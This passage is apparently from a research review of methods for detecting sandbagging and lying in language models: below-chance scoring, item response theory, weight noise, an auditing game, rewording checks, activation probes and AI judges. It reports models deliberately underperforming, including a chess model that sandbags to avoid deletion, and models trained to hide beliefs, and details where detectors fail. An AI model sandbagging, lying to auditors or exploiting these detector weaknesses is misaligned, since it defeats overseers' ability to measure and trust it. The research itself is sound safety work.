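Cacioli tried the clinical method on language models in the study that found that Llama-3-8B chose option E or F 58% of the time. He tested three small models, two with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 3.8 billion. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four sets of instructions, making 24,000 trials in all. Before starting, he registered a rule that the method would look promising only if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the guessing rate, but none did.

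The questions had ten options, which leaves little room to score below chance. On 50 such questions, a guesser would average five right answers and get none about once in 200 attempts, so even a score of one wouldn't be as unusual as 17 out of 50 on a two-choice test. Cacioli's 500 questions per subject were enough to detect an accuracy of about 6% or less, but the lowest score from a model told to underperform was 15.6%.

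The instruction had little effect on two of the models, Qwen and Phi: between 61% and 89% of their answers stayed the same. When Cacioli asked them to pick the *least likely* answer instead, Phi's accuracy fell below 10% in all four subjects and Qwen's in three, with a low of 2.4%. Both models could therefore avoid right answers, but telling them to "deliberately underperform" didn't make them do it. Llama did follow the instruction to underperform, mostly by favouring the middle letters. On physics questions where the right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points under that instruction.

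The middle options might have contained especially tempting wrong answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by giving the models 2,000 questions twice, the second time with the ten options rotated by a random number of places. A model that chooses by letter should give the same letter both times, while one that chooses by content should pick the same text in its new position. Llama was again the only model that clearly followed the instruction. It gave the same letter on 37.3% of questions and picked the same text on 19.7%. The main result was ambiguous, because Cacioli had decided in advance to conclude that a model chose by letter only if it gave the same letter on more than 50% of questions.

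Llama's overall preferences, however, barely changed. It chose E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it, and the shares for F and G changed by less than a percentage point. Two independent choices with these preferences would give the same letter about 31% of the time, so a rate of 37.3% is roughly what we should expect from a model that strongly prefers E but doesn't always choose it. The 50% threshold would have missed this kind of bias.

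After the rotation, Llama got 72.1% right when the answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. If every right answer had been at A, Llama would have scored well below chance without avoiding any answer it recognised as right. A below-chance score is therefore good evidence of avoidance only if the right answers are spread evenly across the positions.

Position bias has innocent causes too. Language models that are answering honestly often prefer certain letters when they are unsure. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that two Llama models chose the same letter every time when asked for an answer letter without a question. A software fault that deletes the questions from a test could therefore look like an extreme case of sandbagging.

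A confusing instruction can have a similar effect. When Cacioli told the models to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one, Llama-3-8B picked option I 99.9% of the time, the same option it picked when it saw only the answer format and no question. It may simply have failed to carry out two steps in a row. With the ordinary instruction to underperform, both models favoured one letter but were still more likely to be right on questions they could normally answer, so they were using the content of the questions.

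Cacioli acknowledges that the false positive rate is unknown, because other kinds of pressure might also make a model favour one letter. The method may also work worst on the most capable models, since a model that can choose a plausible wrong answer for each question can underperform without favouring a letter.

### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

A test-taker who underperforms may also get the wrong mix of questions right. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is. In one version, the probability of passing a question is

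P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose that *a* is 1.5 and a model has an ability of 0. It will pass an easy question (*b* = −2) about 95% of the time and a hard one (*b* = 2) about 5% of the time. Passing the easy one and failing the hard one is about 400 times as probable as the reverse, although both results are one right out of two.

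Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used this to look for models that change their behaviour during a test. They told models to be extremely cautious, either throughout a test of harmful requests or only on some of the questions. Here "sandbagging" includes hiding normal behaviour, whereas it usually means hiding ability. They flagged any result less probable than 90% of ordinary models' results, which sets the false positive rate at 10%. This caught at least 80% of the models that were cautious on only some questions, a likelihood ratio of 8 or more.

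The check largely missed models that were cautious throughout. If a model changes its behaviour evenly, its pattern of answers looks like that of a more cautious model. Detecting the change requires an earlier estimate of the same model's behaviour, just as Llama's score of 15.6% in law was suspicious only when compared with its own 26.4%.

A series of scores might also help reveal deliberate underperformance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes a model that repeatedly takes tests and is shut down if it appears too dangerous. Such a model has a reason to score just below the limit, whereas an incompetent one scores as high as it can. The paper derives a statistical test for telling the two apart from their scores. This method has the advantage of being based on how a deceiver would behave, but Cacioli points out that nobody had tried it on real models.

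### Adding noise to a model

Random changes to a model's weights (its parameters) normally lower its test score, so a rise might mean that the changes disrupted whatever was holding the score down. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this idea in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They add small random numbers to the weights and repeat the test, increasing the size of the numbers step by step.

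In one setting, Mistral Large underperformed without being told to, and adding noise to its weights brought out its full performance. Tice and colleagues found similar improvements in models of various designs and sizes, and call the pattern a reliable sign of sandbagging. The method needs no examples of deliberately wrong answers, but it does need access to the weights, which outside auditors often lack.

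*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the effect on school mathematics problems with a much smaller model, but the score rose for only some of the ten sets of random numbers. The model underperformed mostly by writing down an answer without working it out, and its accuracy depended closely on how often it did this. Noise may have helped by making the model show its working again. An honest model that has learned to answer too briefly might improve for the same reason.

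Luck can also produce a rise, because researchers look for the best score among many noisy copies. If an honest model gets 50% right on 100 questions and noise doesn't change its true accuracy, the best of 20 noisy copies with independent results will score about 59%. The *improvement ratio*, the best noisy score divided by the original score, is then about 1.19. Researchers therefore have to compare a model's ratio with those of honest models that have had just as many attempts.

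When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on models trained to sandbag, the average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't. The difference is probably real but far too small to classify a single model with confidence. Models that were only told to sandbag typically doubled their scores. Noise may be good at making a model stop following an instruction but much worse at undoing what it learned in training.

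### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested the noise method after an exercise between two teams of three or four people each. The red team prepared five models, two of which scored lower on some tests unless they received a secret password. The password gave the researchers proof that a model could do better, which real auditors lack. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

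The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. Its members read the models' answers by hand and with AI tools, and tried many prompts to see if any raised a score. They also used probes on the models' internal activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table shows their overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After the first phase | After the second phase |
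|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |

After the first phase, the blue team was right about only one model in five. It wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident in deploying. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging, because it could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one at most 50%. But exaggeration doesn't explain why it ranked Cedar as the least suspicious.

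Cedar's outputs looked like those of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing in them to show that it was underperforming deliberately. Yew really was a weaker model, a copy of the harmless model that the team was using for comparison, padded to look larger. Its behavior was entirely typical of the small reference model, but the team became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed, because this looked incompetent for a model of its apparent size.

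The AI tools made this worse. Baobab scored 49.9% on a science test, and one tool suggested that the score was "almost exactly 50%" because Baobab wanted to look neither too weak nor too strong. Each question had four options, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. If the tool would also have called 31% suspiciously weak and 70% suspiciously uneven compared with other tests, it would have treated any score as suspicious.

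Prompts were no more reliable. Some unrelated text, including Bible verses, raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of sandbagging ones. Different harmless models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to the others. The team correctly accused Oak of sandbagging, but was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it wasn't, than on the hacking test, where it was.

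Asking a model whether it sandbags is not conclusive either. Cooney and colleagues put 11 yes/no questions about sandbagging to several models. An ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters falsely admitted to sandbagging in six of its answers, and a larger one did so in three. Some models trained to sandbag denied it.

These results come from only five models and one blue team, so they can't give a false positive rate. The red team also designed its harmless models to look suspicious. In an easier trial game, the blue team accused no harmless models and caught one of the two sandbagging ones. Taylor and colleagues trained the underperformance directly into the models. A model that has to reason about when to underperform might reveal its intent in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

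### Why training also improves honest models

In the second phase, the blue team took a single correct solution from a stronger model, trained a suspect on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best. Cedar improved so much on several tests that the team changed its mind about that model. The team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points.

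Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Even an honest model rarely does as well as it could on a new test, because it may not know what form the answer should take or may skip steps that it could carry out. A worked solution shows it the form and the steps, whether or not it was holding back. The most extreme case was noughts and crosses, which most models learned to play almost perfectly because their opponent always replied in the same way and they could copy the moves from the example.

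The improvement therefore measures how far a model's ordinary score falls below the score it can reach with training, whatever the reason. It can also exaggerate sandbagging. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking test by only 13 points, not 35. A 10-point threshold would have flagged the reference model, but a higher one would miss a model that was hiding only a little of its ability.

Developers who only want to know what a model can do don't need to know why it scored poorly. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on the test in question to remove any underperformance, then relying on the improved score. This worked on both sandbagging models, although models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. Training on a different test was less reliable. Cedar improved on most tests after training on one, but Oak's hacking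 score hardly changed when the researchers trained it on something else.

### The same question in different words

Several studies from 2026 look for sandbagging by asking a model the same question more than once. *Same Question, Different Lies* assumes that a model which can't answer will go wrong in the same way each time, while one that is pretending has to choose each time how to look weak. The method rewords each question, measures how far apart the answers are in meaning, and flags models whose answers differ too much.

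Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that this approach caught 67% of sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 13, which would raise a 20% probability of sandbagging to 77%. They also tested detectors that classify an answer by a numerical summary of its text. These caught 89% of sandbagging when the answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model, because the detectors had learned to recognise which model was writing. Lin and colleagues describe the overall problem as still open.

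Real ignorance may not always be consistent. The semantic entropy method works because models often give different wrong answers when they don't know the right one, as with the birthplace of the obscure chemist. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), which tested 16 models, likewise treats a stable answer as a sign that the model has good support for it. An honest model that is guessing could therefore look like a sandbagger. The 5% false positive rate applies to the honest models in the experiments, and might be higher for models that know less about the subject.

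Cacioli's method treats overly uniform answers as the warning sign. The two methods are compatible because Cacioli's compares the letters a model chooses across many different questions, while the other compares the meaning of its answers to different versions of one question. A model that always picks E would look honest by the second method if the researchers reworded a question but left the options in order, because its answers would all mean the same thing. If they also rotated the options, the meaning of its answers would change and it would look suspicious.

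*Playing Dumb* varies whether questions look like a test, rather than rewording them at random. It tested three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on formal and casual versions of the same biology questions, which related to weapons risks. Under normal instructions, the models were about equally accurate on both versions. When told to answer wrongly if a question looked like part of a safety test, they were at least 50% less accurate on the formal version.

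Because the honest models showed almost no difference, formal wording alone can't explain such a large difference. But the author had told the models to react to tone, which was the feature the experiment varied. A model that sandbags on its own might respond to a question's subject instead, and would then fail both versions. The method also works only if models mistake the casual questions for real use, which is less likely when they suspect a test.

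*Propensities Please* (2026) gives models a direct motive to underperform. It presents a harmless data-analysis test as a measure of how well a model could falsify research. The researchers tell the model that it has already answered ten questions correctly, and that developers will remove some of its abilities if it gets more than ten right. They count a wrong answer as sandbagging only if the same model got that question right in a plain version of the test, so they don't mistake inability for sandbagging. But a model that answers a question correctly four times out of five will fail one retest in five by chance, so the failure rate under threat has to be compared with the failure rate when the plain version is repeated.

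## Lie detectors built on follow-up answers and internal activations

Rewording a question shows whether a model answers it consistently. An examiner can also follow up with unrelated questions and look for signs of a lie in the answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues released the best-known detector of this kind in 2023. Most newer detectors use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Both kinds work well on lies similar to those used to build them, but often fail on others.

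### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

After a suspected lie, the 2023 detector asks 48 fixed yes/no questions. Half are about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and the other 14 have no clear answer, like one in a made-up language. The examiner resets the conversation after each question so that the replies don't affect one another. A logistic regression then adds up the replies:

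log odds of a lie = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈,

where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With natural logarithms, a weight of 0.7 means that a "yes" to that question doubles the odds of a lie, and a weight of −0.7 means that it halves them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the weights to about 1,800 answers from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed either to lie or to be honest. The reference distribution is therefore the pattern of GPT-3.5's replies after an honest answer, which the detector compares with the pattern after an instructed lie. The researchers then tested the same weights on other lies and other models.

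| Lies tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with new instructions to lie | 0.99 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca and Vicuna, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| Five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 playing roles with a motive to lie, such as a salesperson | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

When the detector used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies themselves, the last figure rose to 0.74.

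The detector seems to respond more to a model's readiness to keep lying than to the lie itself. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. A model that has been told to lie but hasn't lied yet can set off a false alarm, and one that lied once but has since been told to be truthful can go undetected. The detector could still distinguish a liar from a truthful speaker who had made a false statement, since it gave a low probability of lying when the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones.

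Cooney and colleagues refitted a version of the detector to each model they studied, so a change of model can't explain the failures they found. The detector worked well when they told models to lie about trivia, but was no better than guessing on models trained to hide a belief. One of these models treats its user as a woman. It translates "I was very pleased" into French with a feminine ending, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The detector did no better (a balanced accuracy of 0.51) when the researchers merely instructed an ordinary model to behave this way, so training was not the only obstacle.

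### Departures from normal activations

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* does not require examples of lies. The researcher collects a *trusted set* of inputs on which the model behaves normally, records the model's activations, and flags any new input whose activations are too far from those recorded. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as noticing when an output comes from an abnormal internal process, even if the output looks fine.

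The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average for the trusted set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Suppose that two activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). An input with values of 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1, but one with values of 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9, because the trusted inputs almost never combine a high value with a low one.

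The research group EleutherAI tested this method on models it had trained to answer in two ways. When a question mentions Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can. When it mentions Bob, the model follows a flawed rule, which sometimes gives the right answer. The trusted set contains only Alice's questions, and the detector has to pick out Bob's.

The group's 2023 experiments produced an average AUC of 0.95, but a detector could have achieved this by detecting the name "Bob". The researchers therefore used 16 names to trigger Alice's behaviour and 16 to trigger Bob's, and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted set. They also made the test questions harder than the trusted ones, because people would want to use such a detector where they can't check the answers.

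*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared various detectors on two models. The table gives the AUC for four kinds of question, averaged over the detectors.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| The sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

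The results for arithmetic held up on both models, but most of the others did not. Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob on questions about populations and sentiment, but the detectors mostly missed this. Its scores were also close to 0.5 on three other kinds of question, but it had never learned to answer those differently for Bob, so there was no difference to detect.

Across all the questions, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. A score called quantum entropy did better, with 0.94 and 0.79. It also uses a batch of unlabelled test inputs and gives extra weight to directions in which these inputs vary more than the trusted ones. This helps if Bob's behaviour is common enough to stand out in the batch, but not if the examiner has to catch the first instance.

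More elaborate ways of representing the activations made little difference. EleutherAI found that success depended mostly on the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the total variation. This relative distance was smaller in Llama. The group concluded that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods wouldn't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

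In these experiments, even a correct flag isn't evidence of a lie. The detectors identified Bob's answers about as well when his rule happened to give the right answer as when it didn't. They were responding to how the model reached its answer, and Bob's rule is a bad method rather than an attempt to mislead.

### Why honest answers to unfamiliar questions look abnormal

A one-class detector cannot separate the departures from normal that matter from those that don't. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for questions about city populations, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob's questions from Alice's. The next direction separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones, possibly because it tracked the size of the city. The Mahalanobis distance counts departures along either direction.

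Suppose an honest answer about a small town is average in the first of these directions but lies four standard deviations from the trusted set's average in the second, so its distance is 4. Suppose also that one of Bob's answers about a large city lies three standard deviations away in the first direction and is average in the second, so its distance is 3. The detector will rate the honest answer as more suspicious than Bob's because the trusted set contained only large cities.

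A detector can have this problem despite a high AUC. EleutherAI's figures compare Bob's and Alice's hard questions, all of which may be far from the easy questions in the trusted set. A detector could rank all of Bob's answers above all of Alice's, for an AUC of 1, and still flag nearly all of Alice's if the researcher had set the threshold using easy questions.

A reference set can badly mislead lie detectors, as happened with one set of science questions. By accident, more than 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while more than 99% of those in the test set were "false". An honest "false" therefore looked unfamiliar compared with the trusted set, and the detectors averaged only 0.52 on Mistral.

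Adding hard questions to the trusted set would help, but someone would first have to confirm that the model had answered them normally. The 2026 functional attribution method instead measures similarity by estimating whether two inputs depend on the model's parameters in the same way. It still defines normal behaviour by a trusted set, which must cover the kinds of honest behaviour that will occur in use.

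### Lies of a new kind

A probe trained on examples of lies can learn something specific to those lies, as can any classifier fitted to known liars. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of identical answers, where only the instructions made one answer deceptive. Four of the probes scored above 0.95 on another collection built in the same way. On role-playing conversations, where the deception was in the answer itself, the best probe scored 0.71. Apollo Research's probe had scored 0.96 on the same role-playing collection with a much larger model, so model size may explain part of the gap.

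*Liars' Bench*, a test collection that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes lies from models instructed to lie, models pressured to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and models trained to deny knowing the user's gender, among others. Cooney and colleagues report that in many of these settings, both the follow-up question method and activation probes were only about as accurate as guessing.

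Some of those failures may result from how the collection labels lies. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says without pressure. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg. This counts as a lie, although no reader would be misled. A detector that looks for attempts to deceive would be right not to flag the answer, but would be scored as wrong.

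In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, tested whether detectors would work better if trained on lies that models had produced themselves. The researchers asked models a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the neutral ones. They collected about 200,000 examples across 12 settings. In one setting, a chess-playing model reads that its developers will delete it if its rating rises above 1,200, then picks a bad move and claims it is its best. In another, a star marks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model picks that answer and explains its choice without mentioning the star.

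The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to classify whether an answer was a lie. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without this training. Mixing more kinds of lie into the training data didn't help. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters did well on the chess players, who were also sandbagging (pretending to be less able than they were). Detectors trained on other kinds of lie were almost useless for detecting sandbagging.

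Hopkins and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model that followed the star may have no access to the real cause of its choice, in which case its explanation is made up but not a lie. A model may treat a company's story as true while playing its spokesperson. The detectors could then score well in training by recognising agreement, denial or role-play, without learning anything about lying in general.

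In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of training it to lie. They told 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about facts they knew. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. They then tried the detectors on 13 models trained to hide something. The medians below are balanced accuracies.

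| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The last of these is the researchers' own method. It ignores whether the model says yes or no and uses the model's activations during the reply. The method scored 0.85 on an ordinary model instructed to keep the gender secret, so its poorer result on the trained versions is probably due to the training. Apollo's probe was no better than guessing, even on the instructed model.

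The scores from Apollo's probe still contained some information on the trained models, with an AUC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.52 because the researchers had set the threshold using ordinary conversations, and that threshold did not suit these models.

A fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, which made lies easier for the judge to detect. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

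### False confessions

The simplest follow-up question is whether the model has something to hide, but honest models sometimes confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues asked two ordinary Llama models and five sandbagging models whether they were trained to underperform strategically on certain tests, and all seven said yes. Among these models, a "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The larger of the ordinary Llama models also said it had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective". It falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about four other kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of them. Three other ordinary models, Gemma 3 27B and two from OpenAI, made no false confessions about sandbagging.

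A confession is stronger evidence of lying when it comes from a model that makes fewer false confessions. But the false positive rate has to come from an honest version of the model under examination, since a rate measured on Qwen would make Llama's confessions seem like far stronger evidence than they are.

### Reversed signals

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build the best AI lie detector. EleutherAI's team tried more than ten probes, which often did well on the practice data but no better than guessing on new data. After the contest, the team tested five of them on a wide range of other datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it was significantly reversed, giving lies lower scores than honest answers.

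A probe that has stopped working has an AUC near 0.5. A reversed probe still separates lies from honest answers, but the scores that indicate a lie in one setting indicate honesty in another. On Gemma models, one of the contest's baseline probes had an AUC of 0.71 on one collection and 0.34 on another. Reversing its scores would raise the second AUC to 0.66 but lower the first to 0.29, so an examiner can use the probe on both collections only by knowing in advance which direction applies to each.

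EleutherAI's team thinks the probes detect real signals whose meaning changes with the context. Many of the practice lies, for instance, denied a true statement, such as the claim that Fiji is a country. Suppose a probe learned to detect denial, and 80% of lies but only 20% of honest answers in the practice data were denials. A denial would have a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose someone uses the probe on models that flatter their users by agreeing with false opinions, where 20% of lies and 80% of honest answers are denials. The ratio is then 0.25. If 20% of these models' answers are lies, an examiner using the old ratio would put the probability of a lie at 50% after a denial, when it should be about 6%.

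A probe could also confuse other features with lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on flattery and on lies that reversed the usual link between truth and the user's expectations.

Prompt length can also distort a probe's results. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that worked across model families, formats and languages, which suggests that different models represent deception in partly similar ways. But the prompts that produced lies were longer than the honest ones (about 73 tokens compared with 43). When the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length, the probe still scored 0.87 to 0.90 when transferred between two of the families. In pairings with a third, Phi-3, it stopped working or its results reversed.

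### Detectors that read the conversation

The best results in the contest came mainly from AI judges that read what the suspect model had written. EleutherAI's judge, a fairly small model called Qwen 3.5 9B, first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's answer. It then broke the suspect's answer into separate claims and judged twice whether the answer was deceptive, swapping the order of the two options the second time. This method averaged an AUC of 0.93 on the contest's two validation collections, and 0.95 with some information from inside the suspect model added. Another team did slightly better on the final day. The unrelated questions method, which the organisers supplied as a baseline, averaged 0.57.

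Hopkins and colleagues also got their best results by asking a large model whether a lie had been told. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. Models did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. The high scores are encouraging, but some of the conversations included explicit instructions to lie, which may have made the lies easier to detect.

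This kind of judge partly checks facts. EleutherAI told its judge to count an answer as deceptive if the answer confidently stated anything false, so an honest error would usually count too. The method also works less well when the judge can't check a claim, for example because the claim is about the suspect's own goals or because the suspect has more information than the judge.

Judges can also appear to detect lies in answers that contain no sign of lying. EleutherAI's team took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judges still separated the two groups with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge Qwen could answer the question itself separated them better, with an AUC of about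 0.82. Among questions on which Qwen's own knowledge was the same, its ability to separate the groups was indistinguishable from chance.

The judge apparently used its own knowledge to estimate what another model should be able to answer. That knowledge is reasonable evidence, since models learn from much of the same text, but it counts against an honest model with an unusual gap in its knowledge. If a developer has removed a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, its truthful "I don't know" will look like a lie to a judge that can answer the question.

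### True statements that mislead

Fact-checking can't detect deception when every statement is true. Berger gave three small models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth to choose from. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading truth was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras, which falsely suggests that hippopotamuses do too. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama 67 times. Mistral chose it only 22 times, fewer than expected by chance.

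On Llama, Berger's two probes caught misleading truths less often than lies. The probe trained on bare statements flagged 53.6% of misleading truths. It was 2.4 times as likely to flag a misleading truth as an honest answer, compared with 3.7 times for a lie. The probe trained on replies to questions flagged 74.2% of misleading truths and far fewer honest answers, which raised the ratio for misleading truths to 10.3. Including the question probably helps because a misleading truth is often a poor answer to it. On Mistral, training on replies instead of bare statements raised the share of misleading truths flagged from 57% to 82% but lowered the share of lies flagged from 79% to 65%.

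All of Berger's honest options answered the question directly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the better probe detects an attempt to mislead or just a reply that doesn't answer the question. An honest speaker might also give such a reply after misunderstanding the question. An examiner can often find out which it is by asking again. If the examiner had repeated the question about Mr. Bronston's personal accounts, Mr. Bronston would have had to admit to them, refuse to answer or lie.

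## How to validate a detector of this kind

Most of the lie detectors that failed on new kinds of lie had first done well on lies their builders chose. Validation should expose such failures before anyone acts on the detector's flags. The order of the steps matters because wrong labels make an error rate nearly meaningless, and a wrong reference sample does the same to a threshold.

### Establishing who lied

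A detector's builders need some answers they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. For each deceptive answer, they have to establish that the speaker knew the truth and meant to mislead. Otherwise they may mistake a detector of errors, fiction or obedience for a lie detector.

Experimenters can instruct people to deceive, so they know which answers are deceptive. The volunteers who hid the meeting in the park had seen it, and they left it out because the researchers told them to. Such examples are harder to get from language models. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception by models that they can label with confidence.

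A model's false statement may be a habit and not part of a plan to deceive. A dog that whines at the door may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also have no plan. Researchers can look for a plan by changing what the listener seems to believe. If the model keeps giving the same false answer to a listener who has obviously stopped believing it, habit is the likelier explanation.

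The model may also be writing fiction. In a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and continued in the style of a novel. MASK would label this dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it very often named an AI researcher.

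The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. When Gemini's instructions said that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. When the instructions told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the role once the researchers said it could stop. Calling the first case a lie because Gemini normally gives its own name may mislabel a sincere error.

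Published test collections have these problems too. One part of Liars' Bench counts an answer as a lie if the model gets a weapons-related science question right under harmless wordings and wrong under pressure. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If all of those labels should be reversed, a perfect lie detector would have a measured AUC of only about 0.77. *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis* (2025) warns of the same effect in medical statistics, where treating an imperfect diagnosis as the truth can make a test look worse than it is.

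Wrong labels can also make a detector look more accurate than it is, if the detector makes the same mistakes. Hopkins and colleagues at first labelled an answer as a lie if it moved towards the user's opinion after a hint. But a hint sometimes changes a model's answer at random, and their rule counted every random move towards the user as a lie. A detector that had learned only to recognise agreement would have matched many of those labels. When the researchers had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information, about 25% of the labels changed.

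### What can be done about labels

The easiest remedy is to test for something narrower than deception. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This rule is simple to apply, but it doesn't establish intent, and Smith and colleagues point out that it still depends on what the model believed at the time.

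Researchers can use the model's written reasoning to label its answers as deceptive or honest. If the model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is almost certainly correct. But this method labels an answer as honest whenever the model deceives without writing that it intends to, so a detector that only recognises talk of deception will score very well.

We can be more confident that a model holds a belief if the belief affects what the model does as well as what it says. Cooney and colleagues gave their models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it, such as the French translation mentioned earlier. Their newer models assumed the gender they had learned in 78% of cases. An older model from other researchers, which supposedly believed its user was a woman, still assumed a man 23% of the time. If that model denies knowing the user's gender,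 it is hard to say whether it is lying. Even the better models have a drawback as test cases, because researchers can only include hidden beliefs that show up somewhere, so the test leaves out the models that hide their beliefs best.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has the lie detector. If that player wins 560 games out of 1,000, the result is unlikely to be luck, and the detector is probably useful in that game. But it may not be detecting lies. In the party game Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by identifying the werewolves. The researchers suggest trying the detector on variations of the game.

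None of these methods settles every case. Builders should state which one they used, how many answers they discarded as doubtful, and how the results change if they include them.

### Choosing the reference sample

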